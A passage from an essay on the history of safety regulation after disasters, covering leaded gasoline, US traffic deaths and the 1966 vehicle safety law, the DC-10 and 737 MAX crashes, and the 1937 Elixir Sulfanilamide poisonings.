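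His early evidence had some merit. In 1925 he compared ten men exposed to leaded gasoline with ten who were not. The exposed men's dried feces contained 1.57 milligrams of lead per 100 grams, and the others' contained 1.30. He thought the difference was too small to show that the exposed men had absorbed extra lead.

But Kehoe assumed that common lead levels were natural, when even his unexposed men lived in an industrial country full of lead. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had needed lead-free samples to work out the age of the earth, reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* estimates that blood held 0.016 micrograms per deciliter before the industrial age. In the late 1970s, white American children aged three to five averaged about 15 micrograms per deciliter, and Black children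 of the same age about 21. These averages were far below Kehoe's threshold but roughly a thousand times the natural level.

Kehoe had also counted lead as harmful only when it caused symptoms a doctor could see. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the teeth of children who seemed healthy and found that those with more lead did worse on tests of intelligence and behavior. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* says that there was no convincing evidence of such effects before then, and that later studies found no safe threshold. Kehoe can't be blamed for lacking Needleman's results, but he treated the lack of evidence as evidence of safety, even though his methods could not have detected this kind of damage.

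### The phase-out and the cost

The Environmental Protection Agency proposed the first federal health rule on lead in gasoline on 23 February 1972, seven years before Needleman's study. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* explains that the agency interpreted the Clean Air Act as allowing it to regulate without "irrefutable evidence of harm". This was close to what Henderson had wanted in 1925. A court upheld the agency in 1976. By then carmakers also had reason to want unleaded fuel, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet limits on other pollutants.

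In 1986 the agency cut the limit for leaded gasoline to a tenth of a gram of lead per gallon, but filling stations could still sell it for cars until a federal ban took effect on 1 January 1996. European countries had banned it by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 97 years after the Bayway deaths.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points each. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. As young children, more than 170 million of the Americans alive in 2015 had over 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, the threshold for medical concern in 2015.

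To get these figures, they used blood test results from 11,616 young children in national surveys between 1976 and 2016. No good national data exist for earlier years, so they measured how closely children's blood lead followed gasoline lead from 1976 to 1993 and used that relationship to predict levels back to 1940. They then sorted each year's children into seven exposure bands, multiplied the number in each band by the IQ loss that earlier studies associated with it, and added up the results.

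The total is therefore a model's estimate, and it is least certain for people born before the mid-1970s, who include most of the worst affected. McFarland and colleagues also warn that a single blood test doesn't show how long a child was exposed, and that this probably makes the estimated loss too low. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* goes too far in attributing all 824 million points to leaded gasoline. Gasoline was the dominant source for most of the period, but the blood tests also picked up lead from paint and water pipes.

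## Car deaths before the safety law of 1966

Car deaths were much easier to notice in American cities of the 1920s than the harm from leaded exhaust. On 12 June 1922, the mayor of Baltimore unveiled a 25-foot wood and plaster obelisk in memory of 130 local children who had died in accidents the year before. History News Network's *When Cities Put Up Monuments to Traffic Deaths* puts the national toll for 1921 at about 13,000, double that of 1915. About three-quarters of the people killed in city traffic were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

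*Fighting Traffic*, by the historian Peter Norton (2008), is the fullest account of the protest that followed. It explains that most city people thought of the street as a place for walking, playing and catching streetcars, and of the car as an intruder. Newspapers wrote of "death cars", and juries usually sided with the pedestrian. In 1923 a New York traffic judge said that "nobody has any inherent right to run an automobile at all".

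Americans of the 1920s responded to these deaths by demanding slower cars and harsher punishment for drivers. In *Four Paradigms* (2015), Norton argues that historians, because they looked for the remedies of a later period, have mistakenly concluded that the public simply accepted the deaths.

The memorials also had backers with mixed motives. Bunk's *When Cities Made Monuments to Traffic Deaths* reports that the National Safety Council, which industries and insurance companies had founded in 1913, advised Baltimore on its campaign. Some automobile clubs joined such campaigns because they feared more deaths would bring stricter rules.

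### The Cincinnati vote of 1923

The strictest proposal was a Cincinnati ordinance that would have required every car in the city to carry a governor, a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. According to Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007), 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for it.

Cincinnati voters rejected an ordinance that would have required speed governors on cars, 92,427 to 14,012. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, about five times what the supporters had. The supporters' money all came from one manufacturer, who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. Opponents warned that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city", because visitors' cars would need governors too. They also pointed out that a driver could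 still coast downhill in neutral as fast as he liked.

Historians disagree about whether Americans chose the automobile or its promoters imposed it on them. Norton emphasizes the promoters, and the spending in Cincinnati supports him. But money alone probably can't explain why the proposal lost by more than six to one when three times as many people had signed the petitions as voted yes. Some signers may not have been voters. Others presumably changed their minds when they thought about the city's trade or about driving their own cars.

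The idea was reasonable. In a 1926 survey, two-thirds of police chiefs thought their cities should require governors, though the average limit they suggested was about 35 miles per hour. Cincinnati had 103 car deaths in the year of the vote and 201 in 1934.

### Jaywalkers and careless drivers

The vote frightened car dealers, manufacturers and automobile clubs even though they had won it. They concluded that as long as people blamed the car for accidents, somebody would propose restricting it. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already said that people must learn that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon".

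One of their tools was the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too ignorant to walk properly in a city. Boy Scouts gave cards to people who crossed in the middle of a block, telling them that this had been safe among horses but no longer was. At a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

In Los Angeles, a traffic commission dominated by automotive interests hired a Harvard doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to write a new traffic code. From January 1925, pedestrians downtown had to keep to the crosswalks and obey signals. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, and relied on laughter from onlookers to discourage them. Other cities copied the code.

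The industry also changed how newspapers reported accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, supplied reporters with accident forms. It collected the completed forms, decided who was at fault and sent its statistics back to the papers. Before he had received any forms, George Graham, who ran this effort, announced that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was "now the fashion" to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents, and he suspected a "smoke screen".

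Some of the safety advice was sensible, since children are safer if they stay out of busy roads, whoever is to blame for crashes. But following it meant that the people in danger gave up the street, while cars remained as dangerous as before. Norton concludes that the car repaired its reputation "less by killing fewer people than by enlisting others to share the responsibility".

By the 1960s carmakers were also blaming drivers, citing a National Safety Council estimate that careless driving caused 85 percent of accidents, according to Time's *Why Cars Must and Can Be Made Safer*. As with early airplane crashes, blaming the operator let manufacturers avoid changing the machine.

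The available records made this hard to dispute. B. J. Campbell, an accident researcher at Cornell University's aeronautical laboratory, described the problem at an April 1966 symposium whose proceedings the National Academy of Engineering published as *Traffic Safety* (1967). Researchers had concentrated on drivers, and state accident records often didn't identify the exact spot where a crash had happened, much less how the car had contributed. Anyone who opposed a change to cars could truthfully say that no statistics showed a need for it. Campbell suggested that investigators stop arguing over what percentage of accidents each factor caused. They could assume that the driver, the road and the vehicle each caused 100 percent, and then look for the cheapest way to prevent harm.

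### Deaths per mile and total deaths

People also disagreed about whether the roads were getting safer. The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025):

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 85 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 270 | 14.00 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 737 | 4.92 |
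| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 2023 | 40,901 | 3,247 | 1.26 |

In 1923, there were 17,870 car deaths over 85 billion miles of driving, or about 21 deaths per 100 million miles. By 1937 the rate had fallen by a third, but people drove more than three times as many miles, so deaths more than doubled.

Driving a mile became much safer between 1923 and 1937. At the 1923 death rate per mile, traffic in 1937 would have killed about 57,000 people, 19,000 more than it did. But deaths grew much faster than the population, which rose by only about 15 percent, so an average American's chance of dying in traffic increased by more than 80 percent. Deaths per mile are still the better measure of safety, though that rate can fall just because people drive more, and the extra driving doesn't benefit the pedestrians who are run over.

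After 1961 the rate stopped giving the industry any comfort, because it rose along with the deaths. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), a history of federal road safety policy in these years, quotes Howard Pyle, head of the National Safety Council, on the record toll of 1962. In earlier years, he said, a falling rate had usually outweighed a small rise in deaths, but now the rate had risen as well. He called this "a critical turning point". (The council's counts run higher than the government's, but both show the same reversal.)

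### The second collision

By then some researchers were asking how to reduce injuries in crashes as well as how to prevent them. When a car hits a tree, the car stops but the people inside keep moving until they hit the steering wheel, the dashboard or the windshield. Safety engineers call this impact the second collision. It causes most of the injuries, and a designer can make it gentler even if the driver is drunk or careless.

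In 1917, Hugh De Haven was training as a pilot in Texas when he survived a midair collision and a fall of 500 feet. Other pilots attributed his survival to luck. Nader writes in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety* that De Haven looked for a physical explanation and began to connect pilots' head injuries with hard structures in the cockpit. In 1942 he published an analysis of eight falls from 50 to 150 feet. The survivors had landed on something that gave way a little and spread the force over the body. That year he started a crash injury project at Cornell.

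The shorter the distance over which a person stops in a crash, the greater the force on the body. For a steady stop, the deceleration is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. At 30 miles per hour, or 44 feet per second, someone who stops over three feet feels about ten times the force of gravity. If a steel dashboard stops the head in two inches, the force is about 180 times gravity. A seat belt and a front end that crumples lengthen the stopping distance. Padding adds a little more distance and spreads the load.

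John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, tested on himself how much force a body could survive. In December 1954 he rode a rocket sled that reached 632 miles per hour and stopped in 1.4 seconds. Strapped in tightly, he withstood more than 40 times the force of gravity and recovered. This showed that many people were dying in crashes that the human body could survive.

William Haddon, a physician in New York State's health department, turned the idea into a general method. He divided every accident into three stages, before, during and after the crash, and asked what could reduce the harm at each. He told the 1966 symposium that even if drivers caused most crashes, it was "illogical nonsense" to conclude that the vehicle didn't matter once the crash had begun. He estimated that badly designed steering assemblies had killed at least a quarter of a million of the roughly half a million drivers who had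 died in crashes in the United States.

Haddon did credit carmakers with improving door latches since the mid-1950s, which kept people from being thrown out. The companies' main excuse for not doing more was that safety didn't sell. They cited the 1956 Ford, which had flopped after the company promoted it heavily as a safe car, according to Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*. Most people didn't use seat belts either, though a Cornell researcher estimated that universal use would save more than 17,000 lives a year. The excuse had some truth in it, but, as with the licensing of steamboat engineers, it was also a reason for a rule that applied to every competitor.

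### Ralph Nader and the Act of 1966

Congress started with the government's own cars, passing a law in August 1964 that required federal agencies to buy only cars with safety devices that met set standards. The first list, published in June 1965, included padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages and impact-absorbing steering columns. The government bought so many cars that it could influence what carmakers produced, as the armies did when they refused dangerous airplanes, but private buyers still had to choose from what carmakers offered.

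On 22 March 1965, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety. That August, Congress asked the states to adopt safety programs under federal standards. The House had wanted to withhold highway money from states that didn't comply, but the final version dropped the penalty.

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. In the first chapter he attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car with a rear engine. Nader later claimed in *Unsafe at Any Speed 55th Anniversary Auto Safety Report* (2021) that no engineering schools had been focusing on vehicle safety. This is unfair to Cornell, whose research had helped make his case possible.

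General Motors hired private detectives, who followed Nader and questioned his acquaintances about his private life. When reporters found out, Ribicoff summoned the company's president, James Roche. On 22 March 1966, Roche apologized to Nader in front of the subcommittee and television cameras. The scandal made the book famous and badly damaged the company's influence in Congress.

President Lyndon Johnson, meanwhile, based his argument on total deaths, saying in a speech quoted in National History Day's *Unsafe at Any Speed* that 50,000 people had died the year before and that "the tragic totals have mounted every year". On 9 September he signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set binding standards for all new cars and penalize makers who broke them. Haddon became head of the new safety agency in October. The first standards required seat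 belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels, safer windshields and dual brakes.

General Motors' treatment of its critic Ralph Nader, rather than any single crash, drew the attention that led to this law. It came when deaths and death rates had been rising for several years and researchers had a remedy ready, so it created a chance to legislate that 40 years of individual crashes had not. A binding rule came 24 years after De Haven's study of falls.

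### Did the law save lives?

Safety advocates often answer with the death rate, but it was falling long before the law. Deaths per mile fell by 77 percent between 1923 and 1961, without any federal standards for cars, and by the same percentage between 1966 and 2023. Roads, medicine and drivers' habits were changing in both periods. In 1974, for instance, after an oil embargo and a new national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, deaths fell by 16 percent while travel fell by less than 3 percent. Common Dreams (2016) cites an estimate by the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, that 3.5 million lives were saved between 1966 and 2014. The federal figures produce almost exactly this number if you assume that the 1966 rate would otherwise have lasted for the whole period, but that assumption gives the law far too much credit.

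Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his research assistant compared this estimate with the actual toll and couldn't find any benefit. He reasoned that people drive less carefully when a crash is less likely to hurt them. Safer cars would then protect their occupants in each crash but also cause more crashes, some of which would kill pedestrians. The abstract of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, more cautiously calls the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

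The idea is plausible, but drivers would have to change their behavior a lot to cancel the whole benefit. If new equipment made each crash 20 percent less deadly, drivers would need to have 25 percent more crashes of the same severity to bring deaths back to the old level. Robertson (1977) objected in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that several other researchers had found that belts and the new designs substantially reduced occupants' deaths in crashes.

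Later economists tested the claim with more data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the benefit of the equipment seemed to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no such effect. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests have found some offsetting but used aggregate data, which makes it hard to separate changes in how people drive from other changes at the same time.

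Most likely, some drivers did take more risks, but the standards still saved many lives, though far fewer than 3.5 million. The Act therefore rates as an effective law on the five-grade scale, although the size of its effect is less certain than its direction.

Leonard Evans, a former General Motors researcher, makes a different criticism on his website, Science Serving Society. He compares a 50 percent fall in Canadian road deaths with a 16 percent fall in American ones. Because people in both countries drive similar cars, he blames the difference on an American preoccupation with vehicles. If he is right, the United States, which had paid too little attention to cars before 1966, then lost lives by paying too little attention to drivers.

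## The DC-10 cargo door and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners came under federal safety law 40 years before cars did. By 1971, when the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 began carrying passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve every new airliner's design and could order airlines to make repairs. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigated accidents and recommended changes. Yet the DC-10 had two accidents with the same cause, and so did the Boeing 737 MAX more than 40 years later. Both times, officials understood the main fault within weeks of the first accident but let the airplane keep flying.

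### How a cargo door could disable the controls

At altitude, the air inside an airliner pushes outward on its doors. The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outward, so only its latches held it shut against that pressure. An electric motor turned the latches around rollers on the door sill until they were far enough around that pressure on the door could not force them back. A worker then closed a handle on the outside, which slid a lockpin behind each latch and shut a small vent door. If the latches stopped short, the pins were supposed to keep the handle from closing. The vent door would then stay open and prevent the airplane from pressurizing.

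On 12 June 1972, the cargo door latches on an American Airlines DC-10 did not close fully at Detroit. The worker closing the door had trouble with the handle and forced it shut with his knee. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* (1973) describes tests showing that about 120 pounds of force could close the handle with the locking pins out of place. The force bent a tube inside the door, and the bent tube could press the switch that turned off the cockpit warning light. The crew took off believing the door was locked.

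At 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the pressure sheared two bolts in the latch mechanism and the door blew off. The cargo hold lost its air at once, and the higher pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the cabin floor down into the hold. The cables that worked the tail controls ran through the floor beams. The collapse jammed the rudder, broke both elevator cables on the left side and cut the controls of the tail engine. Captain Bryce McCormick had studied how to fly a DC-10 on engine thrust if its controls failed, according to *Part of the cargo door on American Airlines DC-10 N103AA* (2008). He landed back at Detroit with 11 of the 67 people on board slightly hurt.

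### From Windsor to Paris

Even before Windsor, three airlines had reported that the latch motors sometimes failed. On 30 May McDonnell Douglas issued a service bulletin that recommended thicker wires to give the motors more power, but it presented the fault as a cause of flight delays, not as a danger. Airlines are free to ignore service bulletins, and American had not replaced the wires by the time of the accident, less than two weeks later.

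The accident board was much clearer. On 6 July, 24 days after the accident, it recommended that the FAA require a lock whose handle could not close unless the pins were in place. It also recommended vents between the cabin and the hold, so that air could escape downward without breaking the floor. The vents would have protected the controls even if a door opened for an unforeseen reason.

John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, wrote back the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would make the changes in McDonnell Douglas's bulletins within 300 hours. He added that complete venting might not be feasible. The FAA did not issue an airworthiness directive, which airlines would have had to obey. Shaffer had reportedly settled this with Jackson McGowen, who ran the manufacturer's Douglas division, in what people later called a gentleman's agreement.

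On 27 June, Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, wrote a memorandum predicting that cargo doors would come open in flight and that airplanes would be lost. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* (2026), an article on a company blog, reports that nobody sent the memorandum to McDonnell Douglas and that lawyers found it after the next accident. If so, it doesn't show that the manufacturer or the FAA ignored Applegate. But the FAA hardly needed the memorandum, because the accident board had already explained how an open door could disable the controls.

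On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. At about 11,000 feet the same door blew off, the floor collapsed, and the crew lost control of the tail. The airplane hit a forest 77 seconds later, according to SKYbrary's *DC10, en-route, Paris France, 1974*, and all 346 people on board died.

BEA, the French accident bureau, notes that the floor was lightly loaded at Windsor and heavily loaded over France. The people in the first accident were therefore lucky, and their survival was not evidence that a DC-10 could usually survive losing this door. The official French report, reprinted in British translation as *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), states that the risks "had already become evident" at Windsor and that no effective correction followed. It puts the accidents 19 months apart, but their dates are nearly 21 months apart.

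Shaffer's doubts about venting may have been reasonable, but they didn't apply to the lock. The FAA could have ordered a better lock at once and gone on studying the vents. A directive might not have saved the Turkish airplane, since mechanics can do required work badly too, but it would have made the repair compulsory. Instead, the FAA relied on bulletins, which worked much like a voluntary standard, and made changes to the door mandatory only after the Paris crash.

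### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down for up to ten seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches, but MCAS might start again five seconds after they released them. To stop it completely, they had to cut off power to the stabilizer's motor with two other switches.

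Boeing used a single sensor because its safety analysis did not rate the risk as catastrophic, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. Boeing expected pilots to correct any failure. FAA guidance allowed four seconds for pilots to recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer, but in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that at least six internal Boeing documents mentioned this test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it. Boeing also asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

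On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep the nose up.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both reminded pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar term might have confused pilots in an emergency. On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing described the system to them. At a meeting with Boeing later that month, an official of the American Airlines pilots' union complained that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". A Boeing official there expected to finish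 new software in "maybe six weeks-ish".

Unlike the DC-10 bulletins, the directive was binding, and the FAA issued it only nine days after the crash. But it counts as a weak law on the five-grade scale because it left the software unchanged and depended on pilots to recover from the fault.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that if the directive stayed in force and Boeing never fixed MCAS, the 737 MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes, killing more than 2,900 people. They assumed that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years, that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake, and that each crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground.

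Fifteen crashes in 30 years averages one every two years, or about 730 days. The next crash came 132 days after the Lion Air crash, less than a fifth of that interval.

Even that comparison makes the estimate look more accurate than it was, because only 387 of the 4,800 airplanes were in service by March 2019. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years and 15 crash, there is one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft flying for one year). A fleet of 387 should then have a crash about every 25 years. The fleet had grown from about 240 since October, so it flew roughly 110 aircraft-years between the two accidents. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1 in 85.

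The FAA's assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to recover was probably wrong, though the agency may simply have been unlucky. At that failure rate, its estimate of 15 crashes implies about 1,500 false activations over the fleet's life, or one for every 96 aircraft-years. The fleet should therefore have had about one between October and March. The second sensor failure came roughly when expected, but the crew's failure to recover was unlikely under the FAA's assumption.

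The table below shows how much the result depends on this one assumption:

| Pilots who fail to recover | Crashes in 30 years | Average time between crashes, 4,800 aircraft | Average time between crashes, 387 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2 years | 25 years |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 73 days | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 15 days | 6 months |

These figures assume that crashes rise in proportion to the share of pilots who fail, and one more crash can't show what the true share was. But two crews had faced the same fault on consecutive flights of the Lion Air airplane, and only the first had recovered. Although that is a tiny sample, it gave the FAA reason in December 2018 to doubt its assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would cope.

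### Reasons for letting the airplane fly

The best argument for the FAA's decision is that the agency expected new software by July 2019, and on its own assumptions, the chance of another crash before then was only about 2 percent. The House committee emphasized the estimate of 15 crashes, but that estimate was for 30 years of flying without a fix, which nobody planned. The committee's emphasis makes the decision look more reckless than it would have to someone who believed the FAA's assumptions.

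Still, a 2 percent chance of losing another full airliner within seven months is high for modern air travel. The FAA also let Boeing deliver nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between the two crashes, which put more people at risk.

Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA in 2019, gave a different reason that December, telling the House committee that after Lion Air "we really didn't know what the root cause" was. The investigation was indeed far from finished. Indonesia's preliminary report of 27 November 2018 contained no analysis, and investigators had not yet recovered the cockpit voice recorder (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019).

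But officials could tell that the software was dangerous without the full story of the Lion Air flight. In its directive of 7 November, the FAA explained that one false reading could push the nose down repeatedly, with "possible impact with terrain". Dickson later acknowledged in writing that the FAA had already decided that MCAS needed a design change when it issued the directive.

Boeing and the FAA also argued that trained pilots could handle the fault. "Pilots are part of the system," Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots moving from the previous 737 should only have to read about MCAS. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, objected that a failed sensor produced different signs from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, so pilots would take longer to recognize the problem.

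This argument was somewhat stronger after November, when pilots had at least heard of MCAS. But it still assumed that they could diagnose the fault correctly within seconds, while several other alarms were going off. Boeing had less excuse than the FAA for relying on this argument, because Boeing knew about its test pilot's failure in the simulator.

The FAA depended on Boeing for much of what it knew about the airplane. It had delegated some of the approval work to Boeing employees, and Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the inspector general found that key FAA engineers did not know Boeing had later revised MCAS. The FAA first reviewed the system in detail in January 2019, almost two years after approving the airplane. In a draft that February, FAA reviewers concluded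 that Boeing had broken no rules.

Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, so it calls for some caution. The committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Two of them had earlier argued that the FAA followed its approval process, in a statement printed in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing* (2020). The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General agreed on that point, but it also found that weaknesses in the process had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The rules therefore needed changing even if officials followed them.

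### The groundings and the 2020 law

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Together, the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 passengers and crew, the same number as died in the DC-10 crash near Paris.

Within two days China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries had grounded the airplane. On the evening of 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials the flight paths from the two accidents, which looked alike. It also reported that a part from the Ethiopian wreckage indicated that the wing flaps had been up, the only position in which MCAS operated. Bahrami told Elwell they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA announced the grounding at 3 p.m.

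The FAA and the foreign regulators seem to have disagreed mainly about the burden of proof, as the health officials and Yandell Henderson had over leaded gasoline. The FAA wanted data showing that the crashes had a common cause, while the foreign regulators were willing to stop flights until they knew more. The FAA had a point, since two similar crashes don't prove a common cause. But grounding the planes unnecessarily for a few days would have cost airlines money, while a third crash could have killed another planeload of people. The FAA already knew that MCAS could cause such a crash, and it was waiting partly for evidence that Boeing would supply.

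The American grounding lasted 20 months. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), investigators and regulators identified seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents. Boeing redesigned the software to use both flight control computers at the same time.

In December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems like MCAS, and it gives the agency more control over company employees who do approval work on its behalf. A year later, Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation were still examining how the FAA was carrying out the law, according to the committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021).

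This law is hard to evaluate because its main purpose is to catch dangerous designs before the FAA approves them. The new software does more than the law to protect passengers from a repeat of the two crashes.

The FAA acted faster in the next emergency. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the agency immediately grounded airplanes with the same door design, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Bicameral Spotlight on Boeing and the FAA*. The decision was easier than the one after Lion Air because nobody could blame the pilots.

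## Accidents that brought action quickly: a poisonous medicine and Three Mile Island

The FAA could ground the 737-9 at once in 2024 because it already had the power. In October 1937, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed to stop sales of a medicine that was killing people, but no law required medicines to be safe. The agency got most of the medicine back by using a rule about labels, and Congress passed a much stronger law the following June.

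### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide cured streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous, although medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The company began shipping the elixir in early September.

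On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that several patients had died. Its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association broadcast a warning. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later from a New York physician. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA made the company send stronger ones and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search.

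A woman in East St. Louis, Illinois, told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle of the elixir. When he asked how, she said she had thrown it out of the window, and he found it unbroken in the alley. Some doctors hid what had happened. One in South Carolina said he had given the elixir to five people and that none had died, but an inspector discovered that four of his patients had died.

The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. If patients had drunk the rest and died at the same rate, it would have killed more than 4,000 other people.

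The legal basis for the search was flimsy. The 1906 drug law let the FDA act against false labels but not against dangerous drugs. The agency made 25 seizures for misbranding because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case. Walter Campbell, who ran the agency, called the charge "technical and trivial". Watkins, the company's chemist, killed himself. Its owner denied any responsibility, saying there had been "no error in the manufacture of the product".

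By then a bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress for more than four years. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) lists hearings on the bill beginning in December 1933 and on later versions in 1934 and 1935. Ballentine writes that by 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but the bill had stalled. The FDA had also begun to worry about sulfanilamide itself. It surveyed the drug's makers that summer and drafted a plan to regulate it, according to AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, but the elixir went on sale before the plan took effect.

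President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new Act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports from Tulsa and four and a half years after the first hearings. The deaths sped up the bill and also led Congress to add a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. A few simple tests on animals would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, so the new requirement addressed the cause of the deaths. The steamboat law of 1838 had passed even faster after the Moselle explosion, but it barely dealt with why boilers burst.

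Earlier tragedies had not led to a new drug law, although *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* calls it a commonplace among scholars that new regulation follows tragedies. Campbell pointed out that dinitrophenol, a drug companies had begun selling some years earlier, had killed and blinded people and was still doing so. The elixir was probably harder to ignore because this one company's product killed 105 people within weeks. It was also easy to give up because patients could take the same drug as a tablet, so nobody could argue that the deaths had to be accepted to keep a useful medicine available.

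Ballentine credits the Act with sparing the United States the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused thousands of birth defects in Europe and Australia. She was writing for the FDA's own magazine, which had an interest in praising the law, but requiring proof of safety before sale plausibly explains why the country was spared. The Act therefore gets the top grade on the five-grade scale. It did not make Congress any quicker to act without a disaster. Another drug bill was pending in 1962, and Congress passed it only after thalidomide.

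### A stuck valve at Three Mile Island

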